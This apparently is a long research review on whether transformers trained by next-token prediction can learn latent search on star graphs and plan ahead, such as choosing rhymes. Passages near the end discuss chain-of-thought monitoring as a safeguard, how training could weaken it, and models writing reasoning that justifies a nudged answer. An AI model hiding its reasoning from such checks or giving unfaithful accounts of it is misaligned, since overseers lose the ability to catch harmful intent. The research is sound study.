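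The accuracy of the successful forward-only networks rose in two stages. It first reached 1/d, when the networks could follow edges but still guessed the arm, and much later it rose to nearly 100 percent. Learning the edge-following shortcut therefore does not permanently prevent a network from learning the first step.

### Can star graphs rank architectures?

Frydenlund calls the star graph "not suitable for evaluating the performance of novel methods or architectures" for planning. Small changes to the data can make ordinary training succeed, so a new architecture's success may depend on details that have little to do with planning. Frydenlund also cites earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who built a model with special planning tokens. Their baseline, which predicted the unordered set of nodes on the arm, did nearly as well.

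Results for G(5, 5) support this objection, because the same objective can succeed in one study and fail in another:

| Objective | Source | Training data | Result on G(5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | Ahn and colleagues | new graphs in every batch, 50 names | failed |
| Separate heads | *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* | 30 names | failed |
| Separate heads | Huang and colleagues | 1 million graphs | solved |
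| Next token only, small network | Frydenlund | 100 million graphs, 21 names | failed |
| Next token only, Llama-3.2-3B | Thankaraj and colleagues | 200,000 graphs, pretrained model | solved |

These studies also differ in network size and optimiser settings, so the table can't show which detail decides the outcome. It does show that one failure on a star graph is weak evidence against an objective. Success is more informative, because it proves that suitable weights exist and that training can reach them. But several of these methods used a lookahead of exactly l − 2 tokens beyond the next one, chosen so that the prediction from the start would include the goal. With ordinary text, nobody knows in advance how far ahead the useful information lies.

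If the star graph measured a general ability to plan, its ranking of methods should carry over to other tasks. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* tested several of them on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle. The columns give accuracy in percent for three settings of how far ahead the methods predict:

| Method | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 39.2 | 49.7 | 57.3 |
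| Joint prediction | 39.0 | 49.4 | 55.0 |
| Next-latent prediction | 54.8 | 57.6 | 58.7 |

On Countdown, ordinary next-token training scored 33.1 percent and the Belief State Transformer 42.3. Next-latent prediction scored highest, as it does on star graphs, but the other methods ranked differently. Joint prediction had no advantage over separate heads, and both beat the Belief State Transformer when predicting four or more tokens ahead. As on star graphs, comparisons between methods are fragile, because results vary between studies. Separate heads added up to 24 points in this study, whereas Huang and colleagues found a gain of less than five.

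The same paper trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan and measured how many dimensions their hidden states effectively used. Fewer dimensions suggest a more compact internal map. The hidden states used about 53 dimensions with next-latent prediction and 58 with separate heads, compared with 160 with ordinary training and 216 with joint prediction. There is a stronger theoretical case that joint prediction learns a belief state, yet its hidden states were the least compact.

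The extra signal can also help on tasks other than the star graph. When models had to write the middle of a story from its beginning and end, GPT-4 preferred the Belief State Transformer's version to a fill-in-the-middle model's in 64 percent of comparisons (confidence interval 54 to 74 percent). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, register tokens raised the accuracy of the two-billion-parameter Gemma model from 38.9 to 42.1 percent, while separate heads raised it to 40.7. Thankaraj and colleagues trained models to write out the steps of an algorithm that finds connected groups of nodes in a graph. Inserting future tokens raised accuracy on the largest graphs from 27 to 48 percent.

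The gains are much smaller in general language modelling. The next-latent study trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on standard multiple-choice questions. Ordinary training averaged 58.8 percent, next-latent prediction reached 59.2 at best, and joint prediction and separate heads stayed within 0.2 points of ordinary training. All three alternatives were slightly worse at predicting the next token. Gloeckle and colleagues had found similar results with models of seven billion parameters. Predicting two tokens made no difference on such questions and predicting four slightly lowered scores, although both improved summaries of longer texts.

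## How many steps of search training can find as models grow

Most of the successful methods so far give a network easier problems or more tokens to predict, but a larger network might not need this help. The results of two studies seem to conflict on how far networks can learn to search. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, taught small transformers to search 20 steps ahead before writing anything. Xu and colleagues found that even GPT-4o, a far larger model, learned no more than five steps. Both studies trained networks to output only the next node, so there were no later answer tokens to reward the edge-following shortcut. The main difference is that Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long searches in the training data, while Xu and colleagues trained each model at a single depth.

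### Training on searches of different lengths

Saparov and colleagues use directed graphs without cycles, which include star graphs. The network receives the edges, a start and a goal, and must name the next node on a path to the goal. They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search outwards from the start to identify the right neighbour. This is the number of edges in the path to the goal, or in the longest competing path if that is shorter. On a star graph it equals l − 1, so the running example has a lookahead of four.

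Random graphs rarely require a long search. Most of the ones Saparov and colleagues generated had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and almost none had one above 6. They therefore built a "balanced" training set in which every lookahead from 1 to 20 is equally common. For each problem, they laid out a chain from the start to the goal and added at least one competing chain that was no shorter. They then added other nodes and edges, including a chain that can lead into the start. Without these additions, a network could use clues such as the start being the only node with no incoming edge.

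The networks had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. They trained on 883 million newly generated problems with up to 41 nodes. The table gives accuracy on new problems, in percent.

| Training data | Random graphs | Star graphs | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 50 | 49 |
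| Star graphs of mixed sizes | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

The problems in the last column are star graphs of size G(2, 21), because a lookahead of 20 requires two separate chains of 20 nodes beyond the start, which uses all 41 nodes. In the original star graph experiments, Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks guessed on G(2, 20) after ordinary training, while two of the networks here were almost always right on graphs whose chains were one node longer.

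Besides mixing search lengths, Saparov and colleagues removed the causal mask and used more than 4,000 times as many training problems. Frydenlund's mixed-length training, which kept the mask, worked reliably on five-node arms but not on longer ones. So mixing lengths helps, but it may not be enough for a forward-only transformer to learn 20-step searches.

### How the trained networks search

Saparov and colleagues conclude that their networks search from every node at once. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and each layer merges sets that overlap. In the running example, node 3 might first store 9, while node 9 stores 1 and node 1 stores 4. Merging the sets at 3 and 9 adds 1 to node 3's set, and another merge adds 4. This "path-merging" is a learned version of the doubling algorithm from the theory of transformer depth.

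To identify it, they reconstructed the computation on individual problems:

1. At the last position in the last layer, they set each attention weight to zero or to a large value. They marked the weight as important if this sharply lowered the score of the network's prediction.
2. They did the same in earlier layers, and also marked weights whose change strongly affected an important weight in the last layer.
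3. They replaced a node's name with an unused one, or deleted the information about a token's position, and measured how the match between query and key changed. This revealed which nodes and positions the network used at each important weight.
4. They kept only the attention operations that formed a connected route from the input to the prediction.

A problem counted as explained by path-merging if unbroken chains of merges carried every node on the correct path to the last position. In the network trained on all lookaheads, 92 to 99 percent of problems met this test, compared with at most 5 percent in an untrained network.

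These interventions are stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, but finding the merges does not prove that the network uses them successfully. For the network trained on random graphs, the method found path-merging in 88 percent of problems with a lookahead of five, but the network solved only 26 percent of such problems. Saparov and colleagues also acknowledge that their networks may use other rules alongside path-merging.

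The networks did not always double their reach when they could. In the network trained on all lookaheads, 69 to 86 percent of merges joined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues suggest that training did not require it to do better, because it had more layers than it needed. This could also explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 96 percent at 14 but only 67 percent at 16. One network searched backwards from the goal, while another seemed to search in different directions in different layers.

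### Larger graphs and larger networks

Networks learned the balanced data less often as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks at different maximum graph sizes, up to about 50 nodes, with 14 random starting points for each size. After 236 million examples, almost none of the runs at the largest sizes had at least 99.5 percent training accuracy.

A further experiment fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the network's width, from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. Wider networks reached an early loss plateau sooner but were not clearly better at getting past it. Forward-only transformers with rotary position encoding had the same difficulty with larger graphs, and extra parameters did not help them either.

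Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that greater scale will not lead to robust search, but the experiments support a narrower conclusion. Even the largest network was tiny compared with language models, and the amount of training was fixed. The six-layer network that learned 41-node graphs was trained on almost four times as many examples as the networks in these runs. In the balanced data, larger graphs also involve longer searches, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of graph size and search depth.

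Wider networks did no better, which suggests that a lack of width didn't cause the decline. Depth is not an obvious obstacle either, because eight layers of path-merging can reach much further than 15 steps, the longest lookahead on 31 nodes. The results therefore suggest an optimisation problem that widening the network does not solve.

### Training at one depth

Xu and colleagues removed the easier problems from training. Every training problem for a given model had the same number of arms and the same depth, m = l − 1, so the model could not learn shorter searches first and build up to a longer one.

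To compare graphs with different numbers of arms, they convert accuracy a into a skill score:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{a-1/d}{1-1/d}$$

Skill rescales accuracy so that guessing between the neighbours of the start scores zero and a perfect score is one. An accuracy of 70 percent is a skill of 0.4 with two arms but 0.67 with ten. In the study, a model counts as doing latent search at depth m if it beats chance for at least one of five arm counts (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10), with a result that a guessing model would match at most once in 100,000 tests.

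The measure therefore requires strong statistical evidence but not high accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 found the first step in 25 of 100 ten-arm graphs at m = 6, where guessing would give about ten. The threshold was 26, so Xu and colleagues record this as a failure and put the model's limit without examples at five.

The table gives the greatest depth at which each model passed the test. The figures for trained models come from graphs the same size as their training graphs.

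| Model | Training problems | Greatest depth m | Arm length l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, with three examples in the prompt | none | 7 | 8 |

Xu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning so that it had to answer at once. OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for this model, so the seven search steps it managed are a lower bound on what it might learn.

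The small transformer's limit is one node short of Bachmann and Nagarajan's smallest graphs, but the larger pretrained models solved graphs with longer paths. GPT-4o solved graphs with l = 6 and ten arms, while GPT-2 Large had failed at l = 5 with only two arms.

Models get much larger down the table, but depth grows by only a few steps. However, the largest trained models also had the fewest training problems. In Thankaraj and colleagues' experiments, a three-billion-parameter Llama model learned graphs with l = 5 from 200,000 unchanged problems, whereas Qwen 2.5-7B stopped at l = 4 with 10,000. The comparison is loose because Llama also trained on the rest of the arm, but it suggests that some of these limits depend on the amount of training data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limit, but consider it unlikely because one extra step can take a model from near-perfect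 accuracy to guessing, and because more data did not overcome the limit for the open models.

Capacity does not easily explain the pattern of successes near the limit. At m = 4, Qwen 3-8B solved graphs with three, four, five and ten arms but guessed on those with two. At m = 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five arms, and GPT-4o succeeded with every number except four. A model that can handle ten arms should have enough capacity for two, so its failure on the smaller graph more likely means that the training run did not find the method.

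### Two stages of learning

The fine-tuned language models learned in the same two stages as the small transformer. They first learned to name any neighbour of the start node and then, in successful runs, abruptly learned the full search.

Xu and colleagues use these stages to distinguish failures caused by many arms from failures caused by long ones. With ten arms, the small transformer didn't even learn to name a neighbour reliably. With longer arms, it usually reached 1/d accuracy but never learned the full search. Whenever the fine-tuned language models failed, they failed in this second way. Pretraining and size therefore help more with many arms than with long ones.

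More layers, more attention heads or longer vectors did not take the small transformer past m = 3. With eight heads instead of one, or vectors of length 512 instead of 128, it no longer learned even five-arm graphs at m = 3. Stepping back at m = 4 takes four layers, and the original model already had eight, so a lack of layers was not the problem.

### Finding a method and running it

A model that learns to search at one depth can often search deeper graphs than it could have learned to search through direct training. Xu and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on deeper graphs without further training. Qwen 3-32B, trained at m = 5, stayed above chance up to m = 8, and GPT-4o did so up to m = 9. Their abstract and summary figure give eight as the maximum, which conflicts with the GPT-4o result in their text. Accuracy fell as depth increased, so staying above chance at these depths does not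 mean the models solved the task reliably.

Models trained directly at m = 6 performed at chance. Xu and colleagues say the same of m = 7 and m = 8, although their detailed results for direct training stop at m = 6. Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o can therefore represent a partly successful search at depths where direct training does no better than chance, which is the clearest evidence in the study for an optimisation failure.

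The errors on deeper graphs suggest that some models had learned to step back a fixed number of times. Qwen 2.5-7B, trained at m = 3, failed at m = 4, but 95 percent of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm. In the running example, a model that had learned to step back exactly twice would go from 4 to 1 to 9 and stop, but the correct first step is 3. Its accuracy would be below chance even though it had found the right arm. Errors of this kind were less common in stronger models. Xu and colleagues suggest that these models learn several methods at once.

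The decline on deeper graphs, which they describe as a limit on running the search, need not be a limit of capacity. Training only at m = 5 doesn't reward a model for searching beyond five steps, and Saparov and colleagues' small networks ran much longer searches when training included them.

Xu and colleagues also measured what share of the small transformer's attention from the last position to the edge list went to edges on the correct arm. With d arms and no preference among them, the share would be 1/d. In the failed runs at m = 4, it was 49, 34, 25, 20 and 10 percent with two, three, four, five and ten arms, almost exactly 1/d. In successful runs with three or more arms, the share was much higher. With four and five arms, early layers attended to the goal and later layers to edges progressively nearer the start, as a backward search would.

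With two arms, successful networks also divided their attention evenly. Xu and colleagues suggest that these networks follow one arm forwards and choose the other if it does not reach the goal. Alternatively, other positions may do some of the search, as in path-merging. This measure would miss that because it covers only the last position. Xu and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention weights changed the answer, so their evidence for backward search is weaker than Saparov and colleagues' evidence for path-merging.

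### Why easier problems help

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on simpler problems can make a long chain of lookups much easier to learn. In the paper's task, a solver starts with one of N items and applies 2k rearrangements in turn. Half appear in the input, and the other half are hidden but the same in every problem, so the network has to learn them from examples.

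The theorem covers learners that receive only limited-precision averages over the data, a common model of gradient descent. If every training problem uses the full chain, such a learner needs a number of queries, or a precision, that grows exponentially with k. If training also includes chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps, gradient descent can learn the task with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with N and k. Each new length joins two chains half as long, which the network can already handle. The result holds whether the lengths are introduced in order or all at once.

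The paper relates its task to the star graph, but its lower bound depends on the hidden rearrangements, much as the bound for parity depends on an unknown subset of bits. A star graph has no hidden part, because the input contains every edge and the lookup rule never changes. The theorem therefore helps explain why mixed depths work, but it does not prove that a star graph is hard to learn at a single depth.

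A training mixture can also contain too many problems that the network cannot solve. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study a simplified transformer that decides which nodes of a graph are connected. With L layers and non-negative weights, it can handle distances of at most 3^L edges. Training on graphs within this range pushes the weights towards tracing paths. If too many graphs exceed it, training favours a crude rule based on how many edges each node has.

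The same thing happened in ordinary two-layer transformers. After training on random 20-node graphs, they were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed nearly every time on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Nodes in the same chain are at most nine edges apart, which is within range for two layers. When the training graphs contained only distances within the network's range, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned to trace paths. On a star graph, counting edges gives no clue to the correct arm, so training on arms that are too long would more likely lead to guessing or memorisation.

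Additional training signal can also encourage shortcuts if it rewards an answer before the network can have worked it out. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, with information travelling one edge in each round. When training rewarded the final answer after every round, a network was right on 65 to 70 percent of 12-edge paths after one round. It could not have traced 12 edges in one round, so it must have used a shortcut, and it failed on long paths even when given many rounds. Shorter star graphs avoid this problem because the network can find their answers with a short search.

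### Writing the search out

When Xu and colleagues let models write the path backwards, the depth limit almost disappeared. For the running example, the target became 4 1 9 3, which ends with the first step. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 updates and were nearly perfect even at m = 20. But the prompt told them to trace the path back from the goal, so they did not have to discover the method. The small transformer also learned most graph sizes but failed on some with five or ten arms.

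Xu and colleagues then tried to turn the written search back into latent search. They removed the written nodes one at a time from the front, shortening the target from 4 1 9 3 to 1 9 3, then 9 3 and finally 3. The small transformer reached m = 6 on graphs with two arms, twice its limit under direct training, but still got no further than m = 3 with three or more arms.

They attribute the remaining failures to the small model's limited capacity, but this is doubtful. At m = 7, stepping back needs only seven layers, one fewer than the model has. Yet accuracy at m = 7 was zero for every number of arms, worse than naming a random neighbour of the start. It seems more likely that training broke down as the written steps disappeared.

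Saparov and colleagues tested written depth-first search, in which the network receives the nodes visited so far and predicts the next one. Three-layer networks learned this on every graph size they tried, which fits Ma and Sojoudi's proof that two layers are enough. Larger graphs still took longer to learn. Larger networks needed fewer examples but more total computation.

The format of the written search also mattered. A seven-layer network was 100 percent accurate when no backtracking was needed, but only 15 percent accurate at the longest backtracking distance, 15 nodes. When Saparov and colleagues inserted blank tokens at random places in the training searches, accuracy at that distance rose to 87 percent. Since the search itself was the same, the network had probably come to rely on token positions.

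Written steps help less if the useful next step is hard to learn. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes small transformers trained on written random walks over modified star graphs. The transformers tended to loop when the moves that made progress were hard to learn and decoding nearly always picked the most probable next token.

Commercial models also struggled with long written searches. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out their reasoning. On the hard graphs in an existing benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 percent and DeepSeek's R1 scored 96 percent, but the average lookahead there was below two. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly once the problems became complex enough. Models also failed on long chains with no forks, where they only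 had to keep following edges. These models date from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

### Stronger models and richer training signals

*Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that small pretrained models solve several times more latent steps on the same star graph task when they are trained with a richer signal than the answer alone, on the same training budget. The limits Xu and colleagues found for these models therefore depend heavily on how the models were trained.

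Xu and colleagues argue that if models cannot carry out long searches internally, they have to write their reasoning down, where people can check it for signs of harmful intent. Their experiments support this for models that learn only from final answers at a fixed depth. But a change in training can remove a limit on what such training finds, so that limit is a weaker safeguard than one on what the network can compute.

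GPT-5.4 is also no longer among the strongest models, so its seven steps are not the current limit. Broader tests suggest that models are slowly improving at reasoning without written steps. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that frontier models can complete without writing out their reasoning. This length has been doubling about half as fast as a comparable measure for software tasks with written reasoning, which doubled every 182 days. The difference appeared after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes it to gains that came mostly from written reasoning. Human working time is not a count of consecutive lookups, so the trend cannot be used to calculate the longest star-graph arm a model can search.

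## Whether the failure extends to memorised graphs and to language

Noroozizadeh and colleagues, including Nagarajan, found that a network that memorises one huge star graph can learn to find the first step through ordinary next-token training. Bachmann and Nagarajan's search argument does not predict this, because finding the first step from the goal takes as many lookups as it does when the graph is in the prompt. The experiment was part of a study of how networks reason over facts stored in their weights.

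### Finding the first step in a memorised graph

Suppose the graph in the running example never changed, so that node 7 led to 3 and 8 in every problem. Some training examples would be single edges in both directions, such as 3 9 and 9 3. Others would give the last node of an arm, here 4, with no edge list, and ask for the whole arm, 7 3 9 1 4. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a network on the full paths of 75 percent of the arms and tested it on the rest, which had appeared in training only as separate edges.

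The researchers used the graphs G(5000, 5), G(10000, 6) and G(10000, 10). The largest has 90,001 nodes, and finding the first step takes eight lookups backward from the goal. On unseen arms, a 12-layer transformer was either perfect or far better than chance, which is 0.01 percent with 10,000 arms. Mamba also succeeded. When the researchers put small graphs in the prompt instead, transformers of the same design did no better than guessing, as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments.

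The aids that help with new graphs do not explain this success. All the arms are equally long, so the network gets no practice on shorter ones, and the training and test arms share only the start node. The network also succeeded when it trained on the first step alone. When it trained on whole arms, it learned their nodes in no particular order, whereas teacherless networks learn them from the goal backwards.

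The edge examples teach each lookup separately, but not how to chain them. The direction of the edges also matters. On these large graphs, networks that memorised only forward edges failed, and so did networks that memorised only backward edges, unless they were allowed to write the arm in reverse.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by the vectors that the network learns for the node names. A network could memorise the edges as a lookup table, in which each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u) and a weight matrix W records which nodes share an edge. Or the vectors themselves could hold the graph, with similar vectors for nodes that are close together. In the simplest form, the score that links node u to node v is

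$$\text{lookup table: }\ \Phi(u)^{\top}W\,\Phi(v),\qquad\qquad \text{geometry: }\ \Phi(u)^{\top}\Phi(v).$$

With a lookup table, only neighbours get a high score, so the network has to apply W three times in a row to get from 4 to 3. With a geometry, the vectors for 3, 9, 1 and 4 form a cluster, so the network only has to pick the neighbour of the start whose vector is most like the vector for 4. This takes one comparison, however long the arm is.

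In the trained networks, the vectors for the first and last nodes of an arm were more alike than those for nodes on different arms, even on arms the network had never seen whole. When the researchers froze the vectors so that they could not form clusters, the transformer failed to learn the task in 50,000 epochs. Freezing also leaves fewer weights to train, so this result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

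### What the explanation leaves open

The reason the vectors form clusters at all is less clear. Training on edges rewards similarity between neighbours, but the similarity need not extend along the whole arm. For example, three consecutive nodes could have the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), where neighbours overlap but the first and last do not.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue against several possible reasons, partly with experiments on tiny graphs:

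- Path-finding examples aren't necessary, because clusters also form when a network trains only on edges.
- The networks have enough capacity for a lookup table, because they can still memorise the edges of the tiny graphs when their vectors are frozen.
- A lookup table isn't harder to find. A wide network learns one in two steps of gradient descent, while clusters take a hundred steps or more.
- Clusters aren't a more compact form of storage. A star graph has almost as many nodes as edges, so both forms take up similar space.

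A much simpler model, which consists only of node vectors, partly explains why clusters form. Training it on edges favours the broadest patterns in the graph, which are the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph's edges. These patterns reflect distances over many steps. But this model can't store an ordinary lookup table, so it doesn't show why a transformer learns clusters instead of a lookup table.

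A network can instead store a plain lookup table, as one with larger starting vectors and a low learning rate did on a small cycle graph. As with parity, what gradient descent finds depends partly on the starting weights.

When the graph is memorised, training can do much of the search in advance. If node 4 is on the same arm as node 3 in every problem, gradient descent can move their vectors closer together over thousands of epochs. In the original task, the names change with every problem, so a fixed vector for node 4 can't reflect its place in the graph. The network has to work out which nodes are on the same arm from the edge list, in a single pass.

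The two results are therefore compatible. The success on memorised graphs shows that a long arm alone doesn't make the first step hard to learn. The search argument depends on the network having to chain separate lookups, which clustered vectors make unnecessary.

Memorising a graph doesn't always produce this ability. Zhong and colleagues' next-token networks also learned a fixed graph, but tended to fail when they had to combine training paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the networks in an earlier study with a similar result failed because they trained only on paths, not on separate edges.

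The facts a language model learns in training resemble a memorised graph more than a new one. To answer a question such as "What is the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace?", the model must recall two facts. Studies of such questions have had limited or mixed results, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends to natural language.

### Open-ended tasks

Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture about stories involves another difficulty, because the writer has to choose one of many good endings before writing the passages that prepare for it. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four small tasks that require such a choice. The table gives the number of training examples for the largest model tested.

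| Task | What the model has to write | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | two children of the same parent in a memorised graph, then the parent | 50,000 |
| Triangle discovery | three edges that form a triangle in a memorised graph of 999 nodes | 15,000 |
| Circle construction | a shuffled list of edges that join up into a circle of nine nodes | 10,000 |
| Line construction | a shuffled list of edges that join up into a line of nine nodes | 10,000 |

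Sibling discovery imitates wordplay. In the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the punchline comes last, but the writer must know it before choosing "shoes" and "spies". A model's score on each task is the share of its outputs that are valid, not in the training data and not repeats of one another.

Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a language model with two billion parameters. On the two discovery tasks, a mixture of next-token and teacherless training scored nearly five times as high as next-token training alone, even though they chose the learning rate to suit next-token training. The next-token models lost most of their points by repeating training examples. Results for smaller models were less consistent. A diffusion model with 90 million parameters scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size, but teacherless training helped such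 small transformers much less or not at all.

The proposed cause is a shortcut like the one in the star graph. Under teacher forcing, the model receives both siblings before it predicts the parent, so it only needs to find the node they have in common. Training therefore doesn't teach it to choose the parent first, and it has to learn to predict the second sibling from the first. With five parents of 500 children each, there are 2,500 links between parents and children but about 1.25 million ordered pairs of siblings. A model that learned siblings pair by pair would need far more data than one that started from the parent.

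That count assumes the model stores each pair separately. Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out that clustered vectors could let a next-token model infer pairs it has never seen, which may be why such models still produce some valid new answers.

Another experiment suggests that the shortcut is only part of the cause. When the parent came first in the training examples, the shortcut disappeared and next-token training improved, but next-token training still scored far below teacherless training on the original order. Teacherless training also improved when the parent came first.

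The failure is also milder than on the star graph. Next-token models do learn these tasks, only less efficiently, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to close with enough data. For natural language, the conjecture would then be that next-token models can learn to prepare an ending but need more text to do so.

Their only test on natural text was summarising news articles. Larger GPT-2 models with teacherless training wrote slightly more varied summaries at a given level of quality on one dataset, but results on another were mixed. Summarising requires little invention, so this is a weak test of the conjecture about stories.

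### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Other researchers have looked inside language models for signs that they prepare for words they have yet to write. Rhyming couplets suit this purpose because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from that study. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its hidden state at the end of the first line already contained components that stood for "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these components, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the last word.

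Maar and colleagues note that this evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", they averaged a model's hidden states at the ends of lines with each rhyme and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the hidden state at a single token near the end of a new first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

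Maar and colleagues also tested whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. Even with no first line to rhyme with, every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that all of these models plan implicitly.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) caution that the intervention that works in every model, changing the hidden state at the last word of the first line, may not show that the model has already chosen a rhyme. That word sets the rhyme, so the change may only affect what the model attends to later. Ma and Rui therefore concentrated on the line break, the last token before the second line begins.

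In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a prompt with a different rhyme switched Gemma-3-27B's rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts (confidence interval 48 to 78 percent). The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, so these models carried information about the rhyme at the line break without using it there. The estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, but Maar and colleagues also found that Gemma-3-27B was one of the few models they could steer at the line break.

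Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the words before it. They tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct continuation is "an accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right, and suppressing its features for words like "accountant" made "an" less likely. On couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

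The three studies disagree mainly about what counts as planning. Together they show that models trained to predict the next token can prepare for a later word, usually one a short distance ahead, and that larger models do this more reliably.

Planning a rhyme differs from the skill that the star graph tests. A model can find a rhyme through a single association from memory, such as "night" for "fright", even if the rhyme comes eight tokens later. In the running example, the first step comes immediately, but finding it takes three lookups that depend on one another. Results on one task don't predict results on the other, and neither set of results shows whether a model can work out a plot before it starts a story.

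### What ordinary text teaches

Frydenlund responds to the story-writing conjecture by arguing that natural text supplies the decomposition that the star graph lacks. Writers have to look ahead by very different distances. Some stories reveal the backstory one sentence after the event it explains, others only chapters later, and many give hints in between. A model can learn the short cases first and build on them, much as small transformers learned the star graph once the training data included nearer goals.

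The choice between "a" and "an" fits this argument. Many sentences describe the job and then use the word "accountant" without "a" or "an" directly before it. A model can learn from these sentences to associate the description with the word, after which choosing "an" takes only one more step.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how often ordinary text contains easier versions of the hard cases. Ma and Rui found no sign of long-range preparation in general text. Their classifiers predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequency. But the classifiers were simple and trained on only 1,000 passages, so they could have missed information in a more complex form.

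Comparisons of pretraining objectives indirectly test whether the failure extends to language. If next-token training on ordinary text left out much of the signal that planning needs, training models to predict several tokens at once should clearly improve their reasoning, but the results are mixed. Gloeckle and colleagues' models with 13 billion parameters solved 12 and 17 percent more problems on two programming benchmarks when trained this way. The method brought no gain on multiple-choice questions, and Nagarajan and colleagues note that it can harm models of around 300 million parameters.

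Even the gains in programming don't show that the models learned to look further ahead, since extra training signal can help in other ways. These comparisons fit Frydenlund's view that the star graph is an unusual case better than the view that next-token training fails in general, but they can't rule out a failure in particular kinds of writing.

### Writing the plan down first

Models that write out their reasoning can avoid the problem, because the first token they write doesn't have to be the first token of the answer. On a star graph, such a model can write the arm backwards before it begins the answer. Similarly, a model can outline the end of a story before it writes the opening. The model still has to learn which steps are worth writing. Frydenlund's small networks did not learn this when they could list an arm's nodes in any order.

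Written reasoning may help less when a task has very many acceptable answers. Nagarajan and colleagues question whether a model can search efficiently for original ideas by writing out candidates one at a time.

Strong results from reasoning models in 2026 don't show that these models have learned to search in a single pass. A model that writes thousands of tokens before its answer runs through its layers thousands of times, and each pass can use the tokens from earlier passes, so a correct answer doesn't show how many dependent steps any one pass performed.

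The written reasoning also does not always show where an answer came from. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases, the model had apparently settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning, but it took the answer from the prompt and did not have to search for it.

A test of single-pass search therefore has to use new graphs and require the first step immediately, as Xu and colleagues did with GPT-5.4.
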